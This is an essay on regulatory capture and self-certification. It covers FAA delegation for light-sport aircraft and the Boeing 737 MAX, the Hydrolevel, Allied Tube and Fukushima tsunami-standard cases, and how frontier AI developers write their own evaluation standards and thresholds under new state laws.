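The FAA relies even more heavily on the manufacturers of light-sport aircraft, which are small aircraft for recreation and flight training. Under a 2004 rule, the agency does not approve the design of these aircraft, whereas a design under Part 23 still needs FAA approval. ASTM's Committee F37 writes consensus standards, the FAA accepts them, and the manufacturer signs a statement that its aircraft complies. An FAA inspector or a private designee then reviews the paperwork and checks that the finished aircraft is in a condition for safe operation.

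After a few years of self-certification for light-sport aircraft, the FAA checked how well it was working. It selected companies at random and sent two teams of two inspectors, who spent about eight hours at each, according to AVweb's *FAA Finds Self-Certification Process Effective For LSA*, whose title suggests that the early signs were encouraging.

Between September 2008 and March 2009, inspectors assessed 30 facilities belonging to 14 manufacturers and 16 distributors. In its final report, the FAA (2010) concluded that most of them could not fully show that they were able to comply with certain standards. Some manufacturers lacked ordinary quality controls, and many had no system for correcting recurring faults. Distributors often assembled aircraft without following the manufacturer's procedures. Both the companies and the FAA's designees did not know the rules well enough.

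The FAA said it was 93% confident that the sample represented the industry, but its summary gave no margin of error and did not say how many facilities fell short. A majority could have been as few as 16 of the 30. With a random sample of that size, the true share for a large industry could easily be 15 percentage points higher or lower. The assessment is therefore good evidence that the problem was common, but it gives only a rough idea of how common.

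These findings also don't show that most of the aircraft were unsafe. A company can build a sound aircraft and keep terrible records, and an eight-hour visit is better at revealing bad records than at showing whether the aircraft is sound. The FAA and the NTSB were generally satisfied with the safety record of light-sport aircraft, according to AVweb's *FAA Review Raises Issues With LSA System*. But a statement of compliance is supposed to let the FAA rely on the manufacturer's evidence, and many of the manufacturers could not produce that evidence.

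Some of the statements came from companies that hadn't built the aircraft. *Issuance of Special Airworthiness Certificates for Light-Sport Category Aircraft* (2012), an FAA policy notice in the Federal Register, describes American firms that imported aircraft in pieces, assembled them and declared themselves the manufacturer. Other aircraft came from countries without the necessary safety agreement with the United States, and passed through a country that had one so that somebody there could sign. The signatories often could not do what they had promised, such as tracking and correcting safety problems after the sale. The FAA decided that it needed to be more involved and should reconsider its reliance on manufacturers' statements.

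In 2025, however, it kept the basic arrangement and extended it to larger and faster aircraft, including some with four seats. It cited the safety record as a reason for doing so. The main changes to manufacturing under the new rule took effect on 24 July 2026. The FAA's *MOSAIC Rule Frequently Asked Questions*, named after the acronym for the rule, explains how checking now works:

- The manufacturer still decides whether its aircraft complies, and the FAA still does not approve the design or the production process.
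- The staff who decide must have training in how to assess compliance, and the person who signs the statement needs training and certification.
- The manufacturer must audit itself. An outside audit is voluntary.
- The manufacturer must give the FAA six months' notice before delivering a new model, so that the agency can schedule an audit. Whether the audit takes place depends on the FAA's resources.

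The training requirement is a sensible response to what the inspectors found in 2009, when many people did not understand the standards they were signing for. It does less to reduce the incentive to sign anyway. The FAA advises buyers to ask manufacturers for their training records and audit reports, which leaves buyers to do some of the checking. The good safety record comes from smaller aircraft, so it may be a poor guide to how the same arrangement will work for larger ones.

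### The 2020 law and Boeing's authority today

Congress set stricter rules for airliners in December 2020, when it passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act requires the FAA to approve the individual engineers in an ODA unit, and managers who interfere with their work can face penalties. Manufacturers have to disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS. The FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates findings on an airliner's critical design features. The law also requires more documentation of safety assessments and more evaluation of human factors, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (2026).

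The FAA seems to have done more of the work itself since then. It certified the MAX 7, the smallest version of the aircraft, in August 2026, after a process that took almost ten years. The FAA (2026) said that it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew warnings.

The MAX 10 followed in October. It was the first commercial aircraft the FAA certified under the Act's full requirements, according to AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*. However, in 2022 Congress had exempted the MAX 7 and MAX 10 from a deadline for a more modern crew-alerting system. In exchange, it required other improvements, including better handling of false angle-of-attack readings. Airlines have until October 2029 to update the MAX aircraft they already fly.

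Boeing has regained its authority to issue airworthiness certificates for finished aircraft. The FAA withdrew that authority for the MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of problems with production quality. In September 2025, it let Boeing issue some certificates again, with Boeing and the FAA issuing them in alternate weeks. Over eight months, the FAA (2026) saw comparable production quality whether it or Boeing issued the certificates, and it allowed Boeing to resume issuing all of them from 20 July 2026.

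The alternating weeks were a reasonable test, and a better one than asking Boeing whether it was ready. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results, and Boeing's inspectors may become less careful when nobody is comparing results. The trial also concerned whether each aircraft matched the approved design, so it could not reveal much about how Boeing's delegates would treat another faulty design like MCAS.

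The FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years from June 2025. In November 2025, it also widened the ODA programme to include some certification of pilots and other aviation workers, according to the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA, 2025). Ryan (2026) reports that the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, has called for faster aircraft certification, complaining about long approval times and pointing to foreign competition.

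### Could the FAA do all the checking itself?

Defenders of delegation often argue that the FAA has no realistic alternative. The agency would have had to make its Boeing office more than 30 times larger to match the size of Boeing's ODA unit. It would presumably have had to recruit many of the extra engineers from Boeing, and their knowledge of new designs might be out of date after a few years in government.

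Defenders can also point to the safety record. In his 2019 letter, Hart wrote that airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. US airlines had lost one passenger in more than ten years. (A 2025 collision with an army helicopter killed 67 people, but it was unrelated to the FAA's certification of the airliner.) In January 2020, a special committee appointed by the Transportation Department concluded that the certification system was effective and that delegation should continue.

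This record is strong evidence that flying can be very safe under delegation, but much weaker evidence that delegation made it safer, because engines, pilot training and collision warnings all improved over the same decades. The MAX, however, had a fatal crash rate about ten times the worldwide average, with two fatal crashes in roughly half a million flights before the FAA grounded it.

But government inspectors miss things too. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight because factory workers had not put back the bolts that held it in place. The FAA itself had been issuing the airworthiness certificate for every MAX since 2019, but its inspectors examined finished aircraft, in which the cabin wall covered the place where the bolts should have been.

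The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that extensive delegation was not dangerous in itself if the FAA was properly engaged, and it recommended a review of whether the agency had enough experienced engineers. The staffing argument is strongest as a reason for the FAA not to make every finding itself, since 24 engineers could not review a whole airliner. It is a much weaker excuse for the FAA's handling of MCAS, a single flight-control function that those engineers could have studied closely.

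To do that, they would have had to single out MCAS from everything else on the aircraft. Other regulators publish criteria for choosing what to examine themselves, such as how critical or novel a feature is. The team thought MCAS should have counted as novel. Boeing's engineers had not considered it novel, partly because an earlier version was already in use on a military tanker, although the two versions differed in important ways.

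## Regulatory capture in standard-setting

The House report on the 737 MAX lists Boeing's influence over the FAA among the causes of the crashes. Critics often call such influence regulatory capture, but they also use the term for regulators who are merely short of staff or wrong about the engineering. Those problems have different remedies. More engineers would help an overworked agency but might do little to stop a company from filling a committee with its own people.

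### Two definitions of capture

The economist George Stigler did most to popularise the idea of regulatory capture. In his most famous article, *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that industries generally acquire regulation for themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

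An industry can ask the government for cash, limits on new competitors, measures against substitute products, or help fixing prices. Cash attracts new companies that want a share, so Stigler predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to keep newcomers out. A technical standard can do this effectively, because a product that fails it may be almost impossible to sell.

Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks competed best with railways over short distances, so he expected railways to press for lower limits in states where they carried freight short distances. As he expected, among 48 states, each extra 100 miles in the average rail journey went with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher for four-wheel trucks. Limits were also higher where farms had more trucks and where the roads were better. Together,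 the three factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

These correlations have more than one possible explanation, since a state with bad roads has a good public reason to keep heavy trucks off them. Stigler's best evidence is probably that Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served one railway station, but only 7,000 if they served two or more and so competed with the railway. It is hard to see how safety could justify this difference.

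*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) argues that researchers who followed Stigler have been too quick to find capture. Stigler proposed inferring a regulation's purpose from who gained from it. But almost every regulation benefits someone, so finding a beneficiary is not enough to show capture. A strict rule on boiler valves helps manufacturers whose valves already meet it, but it may still be a good rule.

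Carpenter and Moss define capture as a process, or its result, in which an industry's own intent and action consistently or repeatedly direct regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's. Someone who alleges capture should therefore:

- give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's
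- show that the industry intended this and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change

This test is hard to meet. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to regulate US airlines, is a standard example of capture, and Stigler noted that it had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since 1938. Carpenter and Moss think it probably comes closer to meeting their test than any other American case, but they still find the airlines' part hard to prove. They admit that their test may miss some real cases, but they think false accusations are currently more common than missed cases. There is also no agreed list of warning signs, according to an essay in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center.

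Stigler worried mostly about rules that keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss worry more about "corrosive" capture, in which companies weaken rules that cost them money. Corrosive capture is the more obvious danger for a safety standard.

Some scholars treat regulatory capture as a matter of degree. In weak capture, industry influence makes a regulation less useful, but the public is still better off than it would be without the regulation. In strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new system.

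Regulators may also come to think like the people they regulate, which James Kwak, writing in Carpenter and Moss's volume, calls cultural capture. The strict definition covers this only if companies deliberately caused it and it harmed the public. An NRC engineer who came to share an ASME committee's outlook after years of friendly meetings would not count as captured unless companies had intended that result.

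### Other reasons for a weak standard

A standard can be too weak for several reasons, and the evidence for each looks different:

| Explanation | What goes wrong | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The committee gets the science or the arithmetic wrong | Mistakes go in both directions, and members correct them once someone points them out |
| Shared expertise | Regulator and industry rely on the same people and research | The regulator's own specialists make the same mistake without any pressure |
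| Lack of staff | Nobody at the regulator examines the standard closely | Reviews are late or shallow even for companies with little influence |
| Capture | Companies deliberately move the standard in their favour | Messages, payments or votes reveal what the companies wanted and did |

The misplaced decimal point in an ASME equation was almost certainly an honest error. The faulty calculations in the sump guidance look more like a result of shared expertise, since one came from the NRC's own research series. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had only 24 engineers, so understaffing is at least part of the explanation there.

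Where a committee member works is, by itself, poor evidence of capture. *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (American Society of Civil Engineers, 2011) argues that people with a stake in a standard can ethically help to write it if the committee balances their interests, they disclose those interests and everyone acts in good faith. If having a stake disqualified people, hardly anyone who knew how to build a boiler could help write the boiler code.

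The strict test for capture, which requires proof of intent, is better suited to judging past conduct than to designing a committee. Anyone alleging capture should have to meet it, but a standards body can publish its votes and correspondence without waiting for proof that anyone has cheated, as ASME learned from an expensive lawsuit.

### Hydrolevel and the control of interpretation

A boiler that runs low on water can overheat or explode. A low-water fuel cutoff prevents this by stopping the fuel. For decades, McDonnell & Miller dominated the US market with a cutoff that used a float, which dropped as the water level fell. In the mid-1960s a new company, Hydrolevel, began selling one with a fixed probe instead. Water in a boiler surges and bubbles, so the probe could briefly lose contact with it while the level was still safe. Hydrolevel therefore added a short delay before the device cut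 off the fuel.

In early 1971 Hydrolevel won over an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas, which had bought McDonnell & Miller's product for several years. The U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) describes what McDonnell & Miller did next.

John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the Code's section on heating boilers. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and they agreed to ask ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay would satisfy the Code. James and Hardin helped draft the question so that it would get a negative answer, and another McDonnell & Miller vice president sent it in.

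ASME's staff routinely passed such questions to the chairman of the relevant subcommittee, in this case Hardin. He could reply without consulting the other members if he treated the reply as unofficial. Hardin wrote the answer, and a full-time ASME employee signed it without checking it and sent it on ASME stationery on 29 April 1971.

The Code required the device to stop the fuel when the water fell to the lowest visible part of the gauge glass, the tube that shows the water level. Hardin wrote that with a time delay there would be "no positive assurance" that the water would stay above a dangerous level. But whether a delay is safe depends on where the device is mounted. Suppose the water falls one inch a minute and the device waits 30 seconds. If the installer mounts the probe half an inch above the required level, the device will still stop the fuel in time. A federal appeals court later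 made the same point about Hardin's reasoning.

McDonnell & Miller instructed its salesmen to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the ASME Code. Hydrolevel complained to ASME in March 1972. By the time the subcommittee discussed the complaint, James had become its chairman. ASME wrote back in June that the Code did not prohibit time delays, but it also confirmed the intent of the earlier letter and added a warning that James had suggested. Hydrolevel continued to have trouble selling its device.

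*The Wall Street Journal* reported the story in 1974. An ASME committee then investigated and concluded that the society's officials had acted properly, but it did not discover that James had helped write the original question. His role became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in March 1975. Hydrolevel sued within a few months, but before the trial it sold everything it owned, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

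In 1982 the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that ASME itself was liable under antitrust law. ASME argued that it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. The majority thought this made no difference, since Hardin had "apparent authority" to answer for ASME, and customers believed the letter because of ASME's reputation. Justice Blackmun reasoned that if standards bodies were liable only for conduct they had approved, they would have an incentive not to find out what their volunteers were doing.

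Justice Powell, dissenting, thought the decision unfair to a non-profit society that received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone. He warned that ASME might stop answering them. He also thought it odd that McDonnell & Miller, which had benefited from the scheme, had settled for $725,000, while the trial court had ordered ASME to pay more than $7 million. After a retrial on damages, ASME settled for $4.75 million.

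Even before the Supreme Court ruled, the lawsuit led ASME to start publishing the questions it received along with its answers. In a few cases, the extra scrutiny revealed technical mistakes, and ASME published corrections. ASME still answers questions about its Code, so Powell seems to have been too pessimistic on that point.

Hydrolevel easily meets the strict definition of capture on intent and action, because there was a meeting, a plan and a letter. In a November 1973 memo, a McDonnell & Miller executive recommended keeping James on because of his skill in getting code-making bodies to "legislate" in favour of the company's products. The executive called this "a planned strategy" and credited it with helping the company to win more than 70% of the market. The memo matters because Carpenter and Moss require influence to be consistent or repeated, and the court examined only one interpretation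 in detail. The executive may have exaggerated in praising a colleague, but the memo suggests that the letter was not an isolated lapse.

The public was harmed in the way Stigler had in mind. Hardin's letter was, if anything, too strict, and it did not make boilers more dangerous. Someone who judged a committee only by how strict its standards were would have seen nothing wrong.

ANSI's balance rules would not have helped much either. Hardin worked for an insurer, Hartford Steam Boiler, so he would have counted in a different interest category from James. But the conglomerate ITT had a controlling interest in Hartford and acquired McDonnell & Miller within the year.

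### Allied Tube and the control of votes

In 1980, a group of steel companies set out to control a meeting of nearly 800 voters, whereas James and Hardin had needed to control only one reply.

The National Fire Protection Association publishes the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments adopt into law with little or no change. The Code approved certain kinds of electrical conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls and floors, and almost all conduit was steel. Indian Head, a manufacturer, wanted the association to approve conduit made of PVC, a plastic, which it said was more flexible, cheaper to install and less prone to short circuits. However, there were also scientific grounds for concern that burning PVC might give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire.

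One of the association's expert panels approved the proposal. It then went to the annual meeting, where a simple majority of the members present could accept or reject it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) recounts how Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies and sales agents to pack the meeting with new members.

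The steel interests had started planning months earlier. According to the appeals court's opinion in *Indian Head Inc v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation*, Allied pledged to bring at least 100 people and recruited 155, including employees from divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a sales director. Altogether, the steel interests recruited 230 people and paid more than $100,000 for their membership, registration and attendance, or at least $435 a vote.

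At the meeting, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how and when to vote. Few of the recruits had the technical documents they needed to follow the discussion, and none of them explained their opposition. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted as planned, about 70% of the other voters supported PVC conduit (390 to 164). Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which decided that the steel companies had circumvented the rules but not broken them.

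Indian Head then sued. Allied admitted that it had conspired with other companies to exclude the product, but claimed immunity under an earlier Supreme Court decision, *Noerr*, which lets companies lobby the government together even if they want to hurt a competitor. Allied argued that influencing the association was in effect lobbying governments, because so many of them copied the Code.

The Supreme Court rejected this argument by 7 to 2. No government had given the association official authority, and many of its voters had a financial interest in the result. Allied had also organised the votes that decided the question, rather than only trying to persuade a neutral body. The Court added that obeying the association's rules was no defence if those rules failed to stop self-interested members from biasing the outcome. Companies could still present evidence to a standards body and lobby legislatures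 directly.

The ruling gave standards bodies and their members a reason to take the fairness of votes more seriously, but the remedy was limited. The jury awarded Indian Head $3.8 million in lost profits, which antitrust law triples. This covered only sales lost because the Code's disapproval put customers off. The jury awarded nothing for sales lost because governments wrote the Code into law, although Allied itself said this accounted for most of the effect on competition.

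Under the strict definition, there is little doubt about the steel companies' actions. They also changed the result, since the proposal would have passed if three people had switched sides. It is harder to show that they knowingly acted against the public interest. The jury found that Allied acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe, though a company can sincerely hold such a belief and also want a rival's product banned for commercial reasons.

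The association's 1984 Code allowed PVC conduit in buildings of fewer than three storeys, and its 1987 Code allowed it in all buildings. The 1980 vote therefore looks hard to defend for houses and other low buildings, but caution about tall ones may have been reasonable at the time.

One could reply that the public has an interest in a fair process as well as a correct result, and that the steel companies plainly damaged the process. This seems right, but it makes capture much easier to prove, because the accuser no longer has to show that the standard was worse.

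Both lawsuits happened because a competitor lost money and could go to court. If a weak standard suits every company in an industry, none of them has that reason to sue, and the people at risk may not know that the standard exists.

### The tsunami method and the control of information

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The plant lost the electricity it needed to cool its reactors, and three of them melted down. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had used a method from a committee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers (JSCE), a professional association, to estimate the largest tsunami it should prepare for.

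The Japanese government's guideline said only that designers should consider the effects of tsunamis. JSCE's *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2002) gave them a standard way to do it. In outline, a plant owner would:

1. Find the historical tsunamis that mattered most at the site, and check that a computer model could reproduce them.
2. Assume that each part of the sea floor could produce an earthquake as large as the largest one known there.
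3. Run many simulations, varying details such as the position and angle of the fault.
4. Choose the simulations that gave the highest and lowest water levels at the plant, and allow for the tide.
5. Check that the result exceeded the recorded and calculated heights of past tsunamis.

The method was cautious in some ways. On average, it produced a tsunami twice as high as the historical ones. But the committee said there was no established way to calculate an extra margin for error and relied on the range of simulations instead.

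The second step proved critical. JSCE divided the sea floor along the Japan Trench and the southern Kuril Trench, where the Pacific plate slides under Japan, into eight regions. The largest earthquake in any of them had a magnitude of 8.6. The largest off Fukushima was a magnitude 7.9 earthquake in 1938. The 2011 earthquake had a magnitude of 9.0 and released more energy than any other observed around Japan, according to JSCE's *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan 2016* (2016). By the formula in the 2002 method, its size, measured as the product of fault area, slip distance and rock stiffness, was about 45 times that of a magnitude 7.9 earthquake.

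The oldest earthquake in JSCE's list for these regions dates from 1677. If giant earthquakes happened at random about once in 1,000 years, the chance of none between 1677 and 2002 would be roughly 72%. The final check could not reveal this problem because it relied on the same short historical record as the calculation, so both would omit any tsunami missing from that record.

The English edition of the method lists 51 committee members and secretaries but not their employers. Nobuo Shuto, a prominent tsunami researcher, chaired the committee, and several other members were academic specialists. The list also includes a Toshiaki Sakai, and a TEPCO employee named Sakai presented *Tsunami Evaluation Method for Nuclear Power Stations in Japan* (Sakai, 2007) at an international workshop. A parliamentary inquiry later found that power companies had paid for the research behind the method and that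 more than half of the committee came from power companies or organisations connected to them, well above ANSI's usual limit of one-third.

TEPCO's estimates for Fukushima Daiichi changed several times:

| Year | Basis of the estimate | Height above the local sea-level reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Highest tsunami on record nearby, from a 1960 earthquake in Chile | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | JSCE method | 5.7 m |
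| 2008 | Internal calculation with a larger earthquake off Fukushima | Up to 15.7 m |
| 2009 | JSCE method with newer data on the sea floor and tides | 6.1 m |
| 2011 | Level the water actually reached around the reactors | About 14 to 15 m |

The ground around the four worst-damaged reactors was about 10 metres high, so a 15.7-metre wave would flood the plant but a 6-metre wave would not.

TEPCO based the 15.7-metre figure on a government forecast. In July 2002, five months after JSCE published its method, the government's earthquake research headquarters concluded that an earthquake like the one that caused a deadly tsunami farther north in 1896 could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers calculated the effect of such an earthquake off Fukushima. TEPCO's managers decided not to build new defences straight away and asked JSCE to study the question instead. The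 company told Japan's nuclear regulator about the 15.7-metre result on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

Controlling information differs from packing a meeting because it can work without a vote. Nobody had to win one in 2008, because the existing standard gave TEPCO a respectable reason to keep using the lower number, and the company could refer its doubts to a body that the industry had funded and partly staffed. The standard had also gained authority as other organisations adopted it. JSCE reports that the standard became the basis for a chapter of the Japan Electric Association's 2008 guidelines on earthquake-resistant design.

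Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission, known as NAIIC, to investigate the Fukushima nuclear accident. In its 2012 report, the chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster." The commission blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the plant's operator. It concluded that the regulators lacked expertise and independence, and described the result as regulatory capture. It also found that TEPCO had resisted new safety rules through the power companies' federation, partly because the rules might interrupt operations and weaken the company's position in lawsuits.

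Those findings are good evidence of intent and action, but mostly in the industry's dealings with the regulator. They are weaker evidence that the JSCE committee deliberately wrote a lenient method. When TEPCO first applied the method, its estimate for Fukushima Daiichi almost doubled, which would be surprising if the committee had been trying to save the company money. The committee also finished its work before the government published its forecast. Its members may have trusted the historical record too much, as many independent scientists did.

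Defenders of TEPCO argue that even in 2008 the science was too uncertain to justify expensive defences. Few seismologists expected a magnitude 9 earthquake off that coast, and experts disagreed about the 2002 forecast. The 15.7-metre calculation assumed a much smaller earthquake than the one that struck, so its accuracy was partly luck. Japanese courts have given this view some support. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former TEPCO executives, after lower courts had found that they could not reasonably have foreseen such a tsunami.

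Uncertainty about the forecast is a strong argument against convicting someone of a crime, but a weaker one against taking precautions. TEPCO could have protected its emergency generators and electrical equipment from flooding without knowing whether the forecast was right. Two members of the U.S. Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had given similar advice about clogged sumps.

By the strict definition, there is a fairly strong case that the industry's dealings with the regulator amounted to capture, but capture of the committee is unproven. Even so, the committee's membership and funding made it harder for anyone outside the industry to trust the method, and harder to tell afterwards whether the members had made an honest mistake.

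### How much influence does business have?

Three cases that became famous because something went wrong cannot show how often industry gets the rules it wants. Political scientists have tried to measure this for ordinary government regulations, which are better documented than private standards.

Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, studied more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 public comments on them from 1994 to 2001. They recorded whether each commenter wanted more or less regulation, then compared each proposed rule with the final version. Agencies tended to change their rules in the direction business commenters wanted, and the effect was larger when businesses submitted a greater share of the comments. Other commenters had no comparable influence.

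The study is good evidence that business comments matter, but it does not measure capture. Companies may persuade agencies because they know more, and some of the changes they ask for are improvements. For example, the NRC may well have been right to drop its seven-year limit for reactor vessel heads. To meet Carpenter and Moss's test, researchers would also have to show that the changes harmed the public and that the companies intended this. The sample is also small for a government that issues thousands of rules a year, and it is at least 25 years old.

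A study of comments can also miss what happened before the agency published its proposal. In *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters examined that earlier stage for 90 federal rules on toxic air pollution. They found that industry had far more informal contact with the Environmental Protection Agency than public interest groups did while the agency was still working on its proposals. The number of contacts does not show what they achieved, and an agency that regulates factories has to talk to the people who run them. But industry had many chances to explain what it wanted before outsiders could comment.

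When an industry committee writes the first draft of a rule, it influences the rule before the regulator proposes it. Suppose the NRC proposes to adopt a new ASME rule exactly as the committee wrote it, receives no objections and makes it final. A researcher who compared the proposed and final rules would find no change and might conclude that industry had no influence, even though industry engineers had helped write the rule.

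## What an AI evaluation standard contains and who writes one now

AI developers have even more control over the first draft of a safety standard than reactor manufacturers do. An evaluation standard specifies how to test an AI model for a risk, what result counts as acceptable and what the tester must report. The companies that build the most capable models write most of these specifications for themselves, in documents called frontier AI frameworks, and then test their own models against them.

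### Six choices for the drafter

Anyone who drafts an evaluation standard has to decide:

- which harm to test for, and who might cause it
- which tasks will stand in for that harm
- how hard the testers should try to make the model succeed, which specialists call elicitation
- the threshold, meaning the result at which the developer has to act
- how to treat uncertainty in the result
- what the report must disclose

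The harm largely determines the kind of test. A technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that four leading developers founded in 2023, gives the example of a biological attack. Testers ask novices to simulate the main steps, with and without the model, and measure how much the model improves their success rate. A drafter more worried about trained biologists might find that the same model makes much less difference, or much more.

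The tasks can be faulty. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, once a popular test of general knowledge, contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% through correct answers alone.

Scores also depend on how testers run the model. *Understanding AI Benchmarks*, a technical blog post, lists variables such as how long the model may reason, which tools it has, how many attempts it gets and who or what grades the answers. Testers must also decide whether to leave a product's safeguards on. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has looser safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, as Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mythos could therefore fail a test that Fable passes.

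Thresholds are often written in words rather than numbers, so somebody has to judge whether a model's scores meet them. The Forum's example is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one of Anthropic's biology exercises, graders estimated that the work people did with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without it. The figure for the company's Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Anthropic decided that Mythos had not reached the company's next biology threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what number would have changed the decision.

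A report can also leave out what a reader most needs. In 2026 Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compare its public risk report with a private version and other internal data. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR concluded the public report "overall understates" how much Anthropic's development was accelerating. Anthropic's redactions limited how much detail METR could give about its own estimates.

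### An invented cyberattack test

Suppose a standard requires extra safeguards for any model that can break into at least 20% of a set of simulated company networks. The 20% figure is invented.

There are 40 networks, half with current software and half with old. The model works alone and gets one attempt at each. It breaks into six, all with old software, so it scores 15% and passes. The table shows what happens if the drafter changes only one choice.

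| Choice | Original version | Changed version | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | The model attacks alone | A beginner attacks with the model's help | 10 of 40, or 25%: fail |
| Tasks | Both kinds of network | Only networks with old software | 6 of 20, or 30%: fail |
| Effort | One attempt per network | Three attempts, and any success counts | About 13 of 40, or 33%: fail |
| Threshold | 20% | 10% | 15%: fail |
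| Uncertainty | The measured score must be below 20% | The top of the 95% confidence interval must be below 20% | 29%: fail |

The result for three attempts assumes that each attempt on an old network has an independent 30% chance of success. The chance of at least one success is then 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, which gives 13 of the 20 old networks. If the model broke into the same six networks every time, extra attempts would add nothing. A drafter could instead count a network only if the model broke in on all three attempts, which has a 0.3³, or 2.7%, chance of happening. The model would then score about 1% overall. A single success is enough for most attackers, which favours the first rule, though failed attempts might alert the defenders.

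The last row reflects the small number of networks. If they are a random sample of the networks that matter, six successes out of 40 are consistent with a true rate between about 7% and 29%. With 400 networks and the same 15% score, the range would be about 12% to 19%, and the model would pass under either rule. A strict rule on uncertainty therefore gives the developer a reason to pay for a larger test.

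An honest drafter could defend any version in the table, so a developer who already knows that its model scores 15% can find respectable reasons for a threshold of 20%. Setting the threshold before the test, as the Forum describes some developers doing, makes this harder, but it doesn't help much if the developer can still choose the tasks and the number of attempts afterwards.

### Who writes the standards, and their legal status

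Three US states have passed laws that require large developers to publish their frameworks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that these laws have much in common with the European Union's code of practice and the industry's voluntary commitments. They differ in when they take effect and how much outside checking of a company's work they require.

| Document | Who writes it | Legal status in December 2026 |
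|---|---|---|
| Framework under California's SB 53 | Each developer | Compulsory since 1 January 2026 |
| Framework under New York's RAISE Act | Each developer | Signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Framework under Illinois's SB 315 | Each developer | Signed on 6 July 2026, with frameworks and outside audits compulsory from 1 January 2028 |
| Frontier Model Forum guidance | An industry body | Voluntary |
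| EU code of practice | Outside chairs, who consulted developers and others | Voluntary, but a recognised way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act |

The state laws require developers to describe their tests but don't set a pass mark. Anthropic supported California's law partly because it gives companies flexibility in how they carry out their safety measures. The company now keeps both a framework for complying with the law and its older Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary, according to Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). Anthropic argues that the law stops developers from quietly abandoning their commitments. That is an improvement over a purely voluntary policy, which a company can change at any time, as Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. But a company can still change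 its published framework openly. Illinois, for example, gives it 30 days to publish a material update.

Illinois has the strictest checking requirements. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with their own frameworks, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to EIN Presswire's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*. Such an audit could show that a company had skipped a test it promised to run, but not necessarily that a test was too easy.

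TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, as Schweikert (2026) reports in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The objection has some force, since two auditors could interpret the same framework differently. But OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, which passed the Illinois House by 110 to 0. The bill also requires developers to explain how they apply industry standards. If the industry writes a shared standard before 2028, auditors will probably use it, even if no regulator has examined it.

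The laws also depend on a measure of size. Illinois's law covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and gives the heaviest duties to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A computing threshold made sense when developers improved their models mainly by making them larger. As *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains, regulators could track the chips and energy involved and roughly predict what a larger model could do. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* describes the problem that other kinds of training give a different amount of capability for the same computing.

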